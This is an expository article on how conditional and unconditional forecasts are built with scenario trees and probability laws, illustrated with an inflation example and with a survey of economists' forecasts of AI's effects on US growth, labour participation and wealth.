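# Conditional and Unconditional Forecasts: How Scenario-Based Predictions Are Built and What They Demand of a Forecaster

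## What the two kinds of forecast are and how a tree joins them

A forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity. An *unconditional forecast* averages over every state of the world the forecaster thinks possible, so forecasters also call it an all-things-considered forecast. A *conditional forecast* assumes that a stated event, state or path comes about. "Inflation will average 2.7% next year" is unconditional. "Inflation will average 3.9% next year if a war interrupts the oil trade" is conditional, and an economist can believe it while thinking the war very unlikely.

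Economists, central banks, bank supervisors and company planners produce both kinds of forecast, often in the same document. A conditional forecast for each possible state, together with a probability for each state, determines the unconditional forecast by arithmetic. A *scenario tree* lays out that arithmetic as a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive branches, each with a probability and an outcome forecast, possibly in several layers.

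However, a forecast is unconditional only with respect to particular events. The statistician David Draper, writing about statistics in general in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), observed that probability statements rarely depend on known facts alone, because they nearly always depend on a model too, and parts of the model are uncertain. A forecast of inflation is unconditional with respect to an oil disruption if it averages over disruption and no disruption, whatever else the forecaster assumes.

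### Published baselines are conditional

Institutions that forecast the economy usually publish a central projection, the *baseline*. The staff who produce it first fix a set of *conditioning assumptions*, inputs they take as given, and then work out growth and inflation from those, though readers tend to take the result as an all-things-considered forecast. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) write the baseline as p(y | A₀, M₀), which is the probability distribution of an outcome y given the baseline assumptions A₀ and the baseline model M₀. A scenario has the same form but uses different assumptions and sometimes a different model. They write the unconditional distribution, which isn't conditioned on any particular assumptions or model, as p(y).

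In *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) forecasts baseline inflation of 3.0% for 2026 and 2.3% for 2027, conditional on several assumptions. Staff assumed that oil would average $96.9 a barrel in 2026 and $82.2 in 2027, based on futures prices in the days up to 21 May. They took interest rates from market expectations, held exchange rates at their recent average and assumed that the effective American tariff on EU goods would stay at 12% throughout.

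How much this matters depends on how often the assumptions fail. ECB staff traced about 60% of their short-term inflation errors in 2025 to energy prices they had not anticipated, although energy makes up less than a tenth of the inflation basket. Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios*, argue that the bank's central projections could not have foreseen the 2022 inflation surge because they were conditioned on energy futures. Futures prices are roughly the market's average expectation, so a baseline built on them should be close to an unconditional mean if inflation responds linearly to oil prices. If large price rises have more than proportional effects, as ECB staff think they do, the baseline will be below that mean.

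The future interest rate is an awkward assumption for a central bank because the bank sets it. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends that a bank that can't disclose the path it expects for rates let its model generate one rather than assume a path that may be inappropriate. The paper calls the result an unconditional forecast, but it is unconditional only with respect to the interest rate and would still depend on any assumption about oil.

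Everyday usage blurs four terms that need to be kept separate here. A *forecast* is what somebody expects to happen. A *projection* is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, and it is also a forecast only to the extent that its makers believe those assumptions. A *scenario* is a described future state or path together with the assumptions that define it, though people often use the word for the numbers they calculate under it. A *sensitivity test*, the basic step of sensitivity analysis, changes one input and holds the others fixed.

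People often confuse scenarios with sensitivity tests. As Ciccarelli and colleagues describe the ECB's practice, a typical scenario adds new shocks and also changes how the economy reacts to them. For instance, wages may respond faster to a surge in energy costs than to a small rise. For a sensitivity test in June 2026, ECB staff changed only energy prices, raising them to the 75th percentile of the distribution implied by options markets, and found inflation 0.6 percentage points higher in 2027. They also published separate scenarios for the war in the Middle East, in which uncertainty and trade changed too, but did not assign probabilities to those scenarios.

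### A tree for next year's inflation

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict average inflation next year. She thinks it depends mainly on whether a serious oil disruption occurs, and she gives that a probability of 0.25. The central bank then decides whether to raise interest rates or hold them. If there is a disruption, she thinks the bank will raise rates with probability 0.6, and she expects inflation of 3.5% if it does and 4.5% if it holds. If there is no disruption, she thinks the bank will raise rates with probability 0.1, and she expects inflation of 2.0% if it does and 2.4% if it holds.

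The 0.6 and the 0.1 are *branch probabilities*, meaning that each is the probability of a branch given the branches that lead to it. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) defines this structure formally. Each node carries statements such as "disruption = yes" and transitions to later nodes, and the probabilities of a node's transitions must sum to one. A complete history is a path from the root to a leaf, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it.

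| Oil supply | Central bank | Probability of the path | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Raises | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150 | 3.5% |
| Disruption | Holds | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.100 | 4.5% |
| No disruption | Raises | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 2.0% |
| No disruption | Holds | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 2.4% |

She works backwards from the leaves to get the unconditional forecast. Given a disruption, mean inflation is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.9%. Given no disruption, it is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.36%. Averaging these first-layer conditional forecasts with the weights 0.25 and 0.75 gives 2.745%.

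No leaf of the tree has inflation at or very near the mean of 2.745%. The most likely single outcome is 2.4%. Ciccarelli and colleagues write that a baseline should in theory be the most likely outcome, so a central bank with this tree would publish 2.4%, and a reader who took that for the mean would be about a third of a percentage point too low. Publishing the mean has a drawback too. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, warn in the BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) that when the economy faces distinct plausible paths, a range centred on their average may be a poor guide to the uncertainty. This is one reason central banks have turned to scenarios.

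### The laws behind the arithmetic

Three results from probability theory do the work. In each, B₁, B₂ and so on are branches of which exactly one will occur.

The law of total probability gives the chance of any event A:

P(A) = P(A | B₁) P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) P(B₂) + …

In the inflation tree, the probability that the bank raises rates is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.225. The forecaster never stated this number, but it follows from the probabilities she did state.

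The law of total expectation does the same for averages:

E[Y] = E[Y | B₁] P(B₁) + E[Y | B₂] P(B₂) + …

This is the step that turned 3.9% and 2.36% into 2.745%.

The law of total variance concerns the spread of outcomes:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | B)] + Var(E[Y | B])

The first term is the *within-scenario variance*, the uncertainty that remains once the scenario is known, averaged over scenarios. The second is the *between-scenario variance*, which comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. With the oil disruption as the scenario, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.0² = 0.24 in the disruption branch and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.0144 in the other, so the within-scenario term is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.0144 ≈ 0.071. The between-scenario term is 0.25 × 0.75 × 1.54² ≈ 0.445, where 1.54 is the gap between the two branch means. The total variance is about 0.515, which gives a standard deviation of roughly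 0.72 percentage points, and 86% of the variance comes from not knowing whether the disruption will occur.

That share is too high because the tree leaves out uncertainty about inflation at each leaf. More realistically, the forecaster's error might still have a standard deviation of 0.5 points after she learned both the state of the oil market and the bank's decision. That would add 0.25 to the within-scenario term and lower the between-scenario share to 58%.

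Leaving out the between-scenario term can make a forecast range much too narrow. Draper describes a working group of 43 economists and energy experts that met at Stanford University in 1980 to forecast oil prices. They ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios, and their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a price of about $39 for 1986, with a 90% range across the models of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The range covered only disagreement among models within that scenario, so anyone who used it as a forecast range was in effect giving the other eleven scenarios a probability of zero, and one of those eleven resembled what happened. The group had warned readers not to treat the reference projection as a forecast. This is a single case that Draper picked because the miss was so large, so it is weak evidence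 of how often such ranges fail, but it does show how people can mistake a conditional range for an unconditional one.

The same addition works for whole *predictive distributions*, which give probabilities for all possible values of a variable. The forecaster weights each branch's distribution by the probability of the branch and adds them up. Adrian and colleagues explain that the weights are probabilities of the scenarios if all the distributions come from the same model and the assumptions are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Otherwise, a forecaster can still look for weights that make a few scenarios fit an overall distribution, but a weight of 0.2 no longer means that a scenario has a one-in-five chance.

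### Two checks on a forecaster

*Coherence* is agreement of a set of forecasts with the rules of probability. With two branches it is easy to test. Write p for the probability of a disruption. The forecaster's branch means imply an unconditional mean of

2.36 + 1.54p

Suppose she had given an all-things-considered forecast of 2.3% before drawing the tree. An average cannot lie outside the numbers it averages, and 2.3% is below both branch means. Solving for p gives about −0.04, so no branch probability can produce the forecast, and she has to change either the 2.3% or at least one of the branch means.

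Now suppose she had forecast 2.5%. This lies between the branch means, but it implies that the probability of a disruption is p = 0.14/1.54, or about 9%, which contradicts her stated one-in-four chance. To keep both the 2.5% and the one-in-four chance, she would have to lower a branch mean, for example by cutting her inflation forecast for the disruption branch from 3.9% to 2.92%.

The check shows that something is wrong but not which number to change. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a procedure that involves the same kind of conflict. An expert first gives a rough probability for some event U, say 10%. The expert then considers a related event O and estimates the probability of O, the probability of U if O happens, and the probability of U if it does not. In Molly's illustration, combining these three estimates gives 13% for the probability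 of U. Molly keeps both answers when measuring how much O matters, arguing that a changed mind is itself evidence that O was worth considering. The calculation does not establish whether 13% is more accurate than 10%.

Both checks also require the forecaster to make her unconditional forecast independently of the tree. If she calculates it from the tree, she will pass every time, even when all her inputs are bad.

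Unlike the mean, the median of a whole tree is generally not the weighted average of its branch medians. In the inflation tree, the branch medians are 3.5% and 2.4%, and their weighted average is 2.675%. The overall median is 2.4%, because the two no-disruption leaves together hold three quarters of the probability and most of that is at 2.4%. The first check still works for medians, since the overall median must lie between the lowest and highest branch medians. The second check fails because the median of this tree stays at 2.4% for any disruption probability below one half, and so gives almost no information about p.

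When a survey reports the median answer to each question, the set of medians can be incoherent even if every respondent's answers are coherent, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

### What the forecaster has to state

A bare forecast of 2.745% commits its author to one number. The tree asks for a good deal more:

- Branches that exclude one another and leave nothing out. "Oil disruption" and "recession" fail as a pair, since both could happen, or neither. A tree usually needs a branch for everything else, and its outcome is often the hardest to estimate.
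- A date and a test for each branch. "Serious disruption" might become "crude exports from the Gulf fall at least 30% below this year's average for two consecutive months before 30 September". The test must not borrow from the outcome. Molly bans conditions whose criteria overlap with those of the event in question, and rightly: if a disruption only counts when it pushes inflation above 3%, the conditional forecast is partly true by definition.
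- A probability for each branch, given what came before it. The inflation tree needs three (0.25, 0.6 and 0.1), and the rest follow by subtraction.
- An outcome at each leaf, with its spread. That is four means and four standard deviations here, which brings the total to eleven numbers. A third layer of two-way branches would raise it to 23, so in practice trees stay small.
- The mechanism that links the state to the outcome. Why 3.9% and not 3.1%? The answer might run from crude oil to petrol, from petrol to freight and food, and then to wages. Without it nobody can adjust the forecast when the disruption turns out half as large as the one she had in mind.

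The extra work makes it easier to find where forecasters disagree. Suppose a second forecaster also expects 2.745%, but puts the chance of a disruption at 0.5 and mean inflation in that case at 3.13%, with the same 2.36% otherwise. The second forecaster thinks a disruption is twice as likely as the first does, but expects it to raise inflation by half as much, so the two would want different things from a government deciding whether to fill its oil reserves. Molly suggests having people put their own probabilities on each other's trees to find out whether they differ over the numbers or over which questions matter.

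The tree also makes sensitivity analysis straightforward. Raising the disruption probability by 0.1 moves the unconditional mean by 0.154 points, while the same increase in the probability that the bank responds to a disruption moves it by only 0.025. A forecaster with limited time would therefore do better to spend it on the oil market.

### Learning that a state has occurred, and bringing it about

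"If the bank raises rates" can mean learning that the bank has raised rates or making it raise them. Genewein and colleagues treat the first as conditioning and the second as intervening. Conditioning on an event deletes every path in which it doesn't happen and rescales the rest, which also changes the probabilities of earlier branches. Intervening changes only the branch in question, so earlier probabilities stay the same.

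In the inflation tree, a rate rise lowers inflation by 1.0 point if there is a disruption and by 0.4 if there isn't. Yet somebody who learns only that the bank has raised rates should expect inflation of 3.0%, up from 2.745%, because the news increases the probability of a disruption from 0.25 to two thirds. If the bank were instead bound to raise rates whatever happened to oil, that probability would stay at 0.25 and expected inflation would be 0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 2.375%, down from 2.745%. A trader reading the bank's announcement needs the 3.0% forecast, while a committee member deciding on the rate needs the 2.375% one. The same ambiguity affects forecasts that assume a path for the oil price, because the effect on the economy depends on why the price moved.

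## Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on the US economy, 2025 to 2026

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected unconditional and conditional forecasts from the same people. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked several hundred respondents to forecast US growth, employment and wealth, and then to forecast them again assuming that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. Two people may expect different economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to an economy. A scenario tree separates these disagreements, which unconditional forecasts mix together.

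### Respondents

The final sample consisted of 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues usually combine the AI company and policy groups as "AI experts".

Of the 4,866 economists, AI professionals and policy researchers invited, 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for their group. The survey took eight hours on average, so the low response rate isn't surprising even though it paid $100 an hour, but such a low rate leaves a lot of room for self-selection. The economists who answered were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the pool of well-known economists.

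Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent to match the people they had invited. This changed some results considerably. For example, it lowered the median forecast of labour force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress from 58% to 55%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Weights can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as an interest in AI strong enough to make someone spend a working day on a questionnaire.

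### The scenarios and the questions

Each scenario describes what AI systems can do at the end of 2030, across research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes with occasional help.
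- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and draft novels that a publisher would accept, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI competes with the best human workers and can surpass them. No freelance programmer can outperform it, autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days, and robots do housework faster and more reliably than most people.

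The scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not its adoption. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep a system out of use long after it existed. They counted a capability as achieved only if a system could do the task about as reliably as a human professional and for no more than the professional's pay. Respondents therefore had to account for the speed of adoption in their conditional forecasts. An economist who expects superhuman AI in 2030 but thinks firms will take twenty years to use it should give the rapid scenario a high probability and forecast modest growth within it.

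Progress could easily be rapid in software and slow in robotics, so the three descriptions overlap and leave some cases out. Karger and colleagues therefore asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matched events, and to give the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. This makes the scenarios usable as forecast branches, but the probabilities then include some uncertainty about how panellists would judge a mixed case.

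The respondents also saw how an earlier panel of experts had answered a similar question in June 2025. That panel averaged 29.8% for the slow scenario, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists in the new survey averaged 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, very close to the earlier panel only on the moderate scenario. It is hard to know how they would have answered without seeing the earlier figures.

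For each of fifteen economic outcomes, respondents gave an unconditional median forecast and a median under each scenario, for both 2030 and 2050. For some outcomes they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. The "2030" growth question covers average annual growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, almost a year less than the period before the imaginary panel votes on the state of AI at the end of 2030. A respondent who expected most of the AI progress to come late in that period could therefore forecast almost no difference in growth between the scenarios without contradiction.

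### Checking the answers

Respondents who answer all of these questions can contradict themselves in many ways, so Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on the median forecasts, including the two that the inflation tree illustrated. An unconditional forecast had to lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts and be reasonably close to their average, weighted by the respondent's own scenario probabilities. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the closeness check was very loose. It flagged only gaps larger than five times the forecast, so an unconditional forecast of 2.5% would pass even if the weighted average were 14%.

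Other checks were for probable slips, such as scenarios in an odd order, growth above 30%, or employment shares that added up to more than 100%. Karger and colleagues also flagged anyone who expected AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of the sample expected. This last check doesn't test coherence, since a dissenter can be coherent, and asking her to look again may nudge her toward the majority.

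The researchers then emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters they had flagged, explained each problem and invited revisions, but made clear that nobody had to change a forecast they really believed. They offered $50 to people who spent a long time on this. Afterwards, they excluded a respondent's forecasts for an outcome and year only if the unconditional forecast, which should be an average of the conditional ones, still fell outside their range. For growth to 2030, they excluded 3 of the 69 economists and 106 of the 401 members of the public, whom they had not emailed.

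The whole procedure changed the economists' forecasts only slightly. Their median growth forecast to 2030 under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their unconditional forecast stayed at 2.5%.

### What the economists forecast

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The weighted averages are not in the paper. They are the scenario medians, used in place of means, weighted by the average probability of each scenario (38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%).

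| Outcome | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.47% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.59% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
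| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2030 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2050 | | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Labour force participation is the share of civilians aged 16 and over, living outside institutions, who have a job or are looking for one.

Karger and colleagues point to an apparent tension between the 61.4% probability that economists give to moderate or rapid progress and their unconditional growth forecast, which is barely above the recent average. The conditional forecasts in the tree explain most of this tension. Economists expect growth of only 2.6% in the moderate scenario, where AI does a programmer's week of work and taxis drive themselves, so a high probability of that scenario barely raises the unconditional forecast.

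The economists' reasons for their forecasts are mostly about economies and institutions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction and employs several of the paper's authors, summarises them in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists wrote that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They expected ageing populations, trade wars and lower immigration to offset some of the gains, and they doubted that anyone could build power plants, chip factories and data centres fast enough for explosive growth.

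The rapid scenario would still change the economy greatly by ordinary standards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States last had a ten-year period with growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and the richest tenth of households last held 80% of wealth in 1939. By 2050 the economy would be about 25% larger than under the unconditional forecast. But the median forecast in every group is far below the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

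AI experts expected more growth than economists, with a median of 5.3% for 2045–2049 under rapid progress. The median was 4.0% for superforecasters and 4.5% for the public. The "around 4%" in the paper's abstract is the median for economists and AI experts together, so it is higher than the median for economists alone.

Uncertainty is also much wider in the rapid scenario. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 7.0% for growth in 2045–2049, and 45.5% and 61.0% for labour force participation in 2050. A government that planned only for the median would ignore a real chance that close to a sixth of the current labour force stops working or looking for work.

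Karger and colleagues also estimate that AI would account for around 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They subtract the 55.0% participation forecast for rapid progress from the 59.2% forecast for slow progress and apply the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million people, which gives 11 million before rounding. This method assumes that AI causes no job losses in the slow scenario. It also treats the difference between the conditional forecasts as an effect of AI progress, although worlds with rapid progress would probably differ in investment and politics too. Karger and colleagues accept that the difference isn't a cleanly identified causal effect.

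The policy questions are closer to questions about an intervention. Respondents estimated the effect of each of six policies on its own, regardless of the conditions under which a government might adopt it. Economists thought subsidised retraining would raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 points unconditionally and by 1 point under rapid progress. About 72% of them supported retraining. Only 14% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Karger and colleagues asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the results don't show whether economists would want stronger measures if progress were rapid.

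### Changing the growth tree

For growth to 2030 the full calculation is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%

The match with the stated 2.5% is encouraging but not strong evidence that each economist's forecasts are coherent, because the figures are medians across respondents and Karger and colleagues had already removed the most obvious contradictions.

The tree is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. The next table varies the tree's inputs. Where the rapid scenario becomes more likely, the slow and moderate scenarios keep the same weights relative to each other.

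| Change | Mean growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.47% | |
| All of the slow scenario's probability goes to moderate | 2.70% | +0.23 |
| Rapid scenario has a probability of 50% | 2.82% | +0.35 |
| Growth in the rapid scenario is 10% | 3.40% | +0.94 |
| Both a 50% probability and 10% growth | 6.17% | +3.70 |

An economist who raised her probability of rapid progress to 50% would raise her overall growth forecast by only about a third of a percentage point. The mean cannot exceed 3.3%, whatever probabilities she assigns, because that is the highest forecast for any scenario. Changing the forecast for the rapid scenario from 3.3% to 10% would raise the mean more than twice as much as that change in probability, even if the scenario had only a 14% chance.

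In the last row, changing both inputs adds 3.70 points, nearly three times the sum of the separate changes, because the probability multiplies the growth forecast. This matters for disputes about AI because many people who expect very fast growth differ from the median economist on both inputs. A sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time would miss the interaction and make their views look stranger than they are. At least a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more for 2045–2049 if progress is rapid.

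The dates may partly explain why the 2030 tree is flat, but they cannot be the main explanation. AI that becomes superhuman in late 2030 can do little for growth in 2025–2029, except through investment made in anticipation. But the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 still range only from 2.0% to 3.5%.

### Where the disagreement lies

The economist Tom Cunningham reviewed the debate in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI capabilities will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt AI or how well its output can substitute for human work. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by applying the law of total variance twice. They first divided the variance of the pooled forecasts into within-scenario and between-scenario parts, then divided each part into the uncertainty of individual forecasters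 and the disagreement among them.

Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both forecasters' growth predictions have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise. The table compares the results for this pair with those for the real economists.

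| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth 2025–2029 | Economists, participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about scenario probabilities | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

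The scenario accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty for A and B, but only a small part of it for the economists. Learning that progress had not been rapid would reduce the standard deviation of the economists' pooled growth forecast only from 1.49 to 1.36 points, and learning that it had been rapid would raise it to 1.98. Their disagreement about outcomes within a scenario (16.1%) is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities (0.3%).

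#### The missing branch and the negative variances

To do this calculation, Karger and colleagues needed a mean and a variance for every branch. They fitted a normal distribution to each economist's three percentiles for unconditional growth and another to the three for the rapid scenario. For slow and moderate progress they had only medians, so they merged the two into a single branch and inferred its mean and variance from the other answers. If p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the gap between the means of the two branches, then

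Var(overall) = p × Var(rapid) + (1 − p) × Var(other) + p(1 − p)d²

and Var(other) is the only unknown.

Sometimes the solution is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Suppose an economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for overall growth are 1.5% and 3.5%, which implies a variance of about 0.61 under a normal distribution. She gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and her 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in that scenario are 2% and 8%, a variance of about 5.5. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 to the overall variance, which is more than the 0.61 total. Each answer is reasonable by itself, and her medians might pass every check, but she can't be that sure about overall growth and that unsure about growth in a scenario she gives a 20% chance.

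According to the paper's text, 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions failed in this way, depending on the question and year, but the accompanying table gives about 6% to 16%. Superforecasters mostly did better. The public did much worse, with failure rates of up to 42%. Karger and colleagues note that a poor fit between the assumed distribution and the respondent's beliefs could produce the same result without any error of reasoning.

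The analysis excludes the failures, which may have helped its conclusion. An economist is most likely to fail when her rapid branch is probable, uncertain and far from her other branch. The choice of scenario also matters most for these economists, so excluding them probably lowers the between-scenario share, though nobody has published by how much.

#### How well the conclusion holds up

Merging slow and moderate progress is a more obvious problem, since the economists gave the two a combined probability of 86%. With those branches of the tree merged, the medians give an estimated between-scenario variance of 0.113, or 5.1% of the total variance of 2.23, the same share that Karger and colleagues report. With three separate branches, the estimate is 0.190, or 8.5%. The choice of scenario therefore accounts for more of the variance than the published share, but still less than a tenth.

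The merger also misclassifies some disagreement. Two economists could agree on growth under every scenario and disagree only about AI, with one thinking slow progress likely and the other moderate progress. Their average growth forecasts in the merged branch would still differ, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. Such disagreement is common, since the middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. A rough correction based on that range and the median growth forecasts would raise the share for disagreement about scenario probabilities from 0.3% to perhaps 2%, and lower the share for disagreement about outcomes to 14% or 15%. The ratio of the second share to the first would fall from about fifty to about seven, but Karger and colleagues' conclusion would still hold for this sample.

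Comparisons between subgroups also support it. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6%, against 2.2% for the rest, a small difference in the expected direction. Splitting the economists by their views of economics produces a much bigger difference. About a quarter expected growth of at least 5% to 2030 under rapid progress, and their median forecast for participation in 2050 under the same scenario was 46.6%, against 58.0% for the others.

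However, disagreement about AI can play a large role in this analysis only if forecasters think AI will affect the outcome. With two branches, the last row of the variance table equals the squared gap between the branches' pooled means, multiplied by the variance of the forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress. The gap is 5.4 points for A and B but about one point for the economists. If the economists had expected a gap of 5.4 points, the same disagreement about probabilities would have contributed around thirty times as much variance.

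Both sides could therefore be right about different people. Economists who think superhuman AI would add about one percentage point to growth have little reason to argue about when it arrives, but among people who think it would add five or ten, nearly all the disagreement is about the date. Cunningham was writing about a debate that includes such people, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some in the AI industry hold more extreme views than their sample or scenarios captured. They have good evidence about what divides the economists they surveyed, but weaker evidence about what divides a typical economist from someone at an AI company who expects explosive economic growth.

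Respondents can also interpret the composite scenarios differently. If one imagines AI barely past the rapid scenario's threshold and another imagines AI far beyond it, the resulting difference in their forecasts looks like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed the same thing, faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. This gives some reassurance that respondents imagined a similar mix of capabilities, but less that they imagined AI equally far past the threshold.

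They also suggest that respondents may have anchored on the historical data shown beside each question. A chart of growth between 0% and 6% makes a forecast of 3.3% look bold. Anchoring would pull the forecasts in every branch toward past values and shrink the gaps between branches, so it could affect the variance decomposition as well as the forecasts. Without a comparison group that saw no chart, the strength of any anchoring can't be measured.

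### Later surveys and the scenario weights

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, ran a shorter version of the questionnaire between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and slow progress 25%, compared with 40%. Their median unconditional forecast of growth to 2030 was 2.5%, the same as in the main survey, and their forecast under rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly lower than in the main survey.

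As the sensitivity analysis would predict, putting LEAP's median probabilities, rescaled to sum to 100%, into the original growth tree raises its mean by only 0.12 points. Using LEAP's growth forecasts as well gives a mean of 2.71%, somewhat above the 2.5% that its economists forecast unconditionally. Their unconditional forecasts may not reflect their more optimistic view of AI, although medians alone can't establish this.

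Karger and colleagues present the higher probabilities as early evidence that people were coming to expect faster progress, but note that LEAP has a different mix of respondents. For the rapid scenario, the difference in respondents looks like the better explanation. The June 2025 figures that Karger and colleagues had shown their own respondents came from LEAP, whose experts already gave rapid progress an average probability of 22%. In February 2026 the median for all LEAP experts was 20%. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, and the question's wording had changed, but there is no sign of a large rise. The probability of slow progress seems to have fallen, from an average of 30% to a median of 24%.

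By late 2026 there was much better evidence about AI capabilities than these respondents had. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a human professional. A quiz in the survey put this at 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. In November 2026 METR put public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. In the slow scenario, AI completes half of eight-hour freelance software jobs at the end of 2030. AI seems to have reached roughly that level on software four years early, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs and the scenario also sets conditions on cost.

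The new evidence is a strong reason to take probability away from the slow scenario. It is less clear how much of that probability should go to rapid progress, because the scenarios also require advances in robotics. A panel in 2030 could still choose "moderate" if software were superhuman but household robots were clumsy. The effect on the growth forecast is limited either way. Moving all of the slow scenario's probability to moderate progress raises the mean forecast from the economists' tree by 0.23 percentage points, and moving all of it to rapid progress raises the mean by 0.50 points, to just under 3%. To conclude from the new evidence that growth will be much faster, a forecaster would also have to argue that the economists' conditional forecasts are too low.

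In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That is about what Karger and colleagues calculate for 2050 from the economists' unconditional forecasts, though the two figures may be adjusted for inflation differently. Clark's forecast is also conditional, so readers can learn little from it about what he expects unless he gives a probability for those conditions. The same article reports a Forecasting Research Institute finding that about 80% of each group surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

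EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether, by the end of 2033, real US output per person will rise at least 15% in one year from its previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling read the terms as odds of four to one against. Taken at face value, those odds imply a probability of about 20% for growth far above the economists' 90th percentile in any scenario, although a bet between two people is a poor measure of what others believe. The article also reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects average growth of 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession.

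Official forecasts had moved much less. Federal Reserve officials' median projection in September 2026 was 2.4% growth in 2027, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). That is close to the 2.5% the surveyed economists expected for 2025–2029. Most of the official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected had been around 2%.

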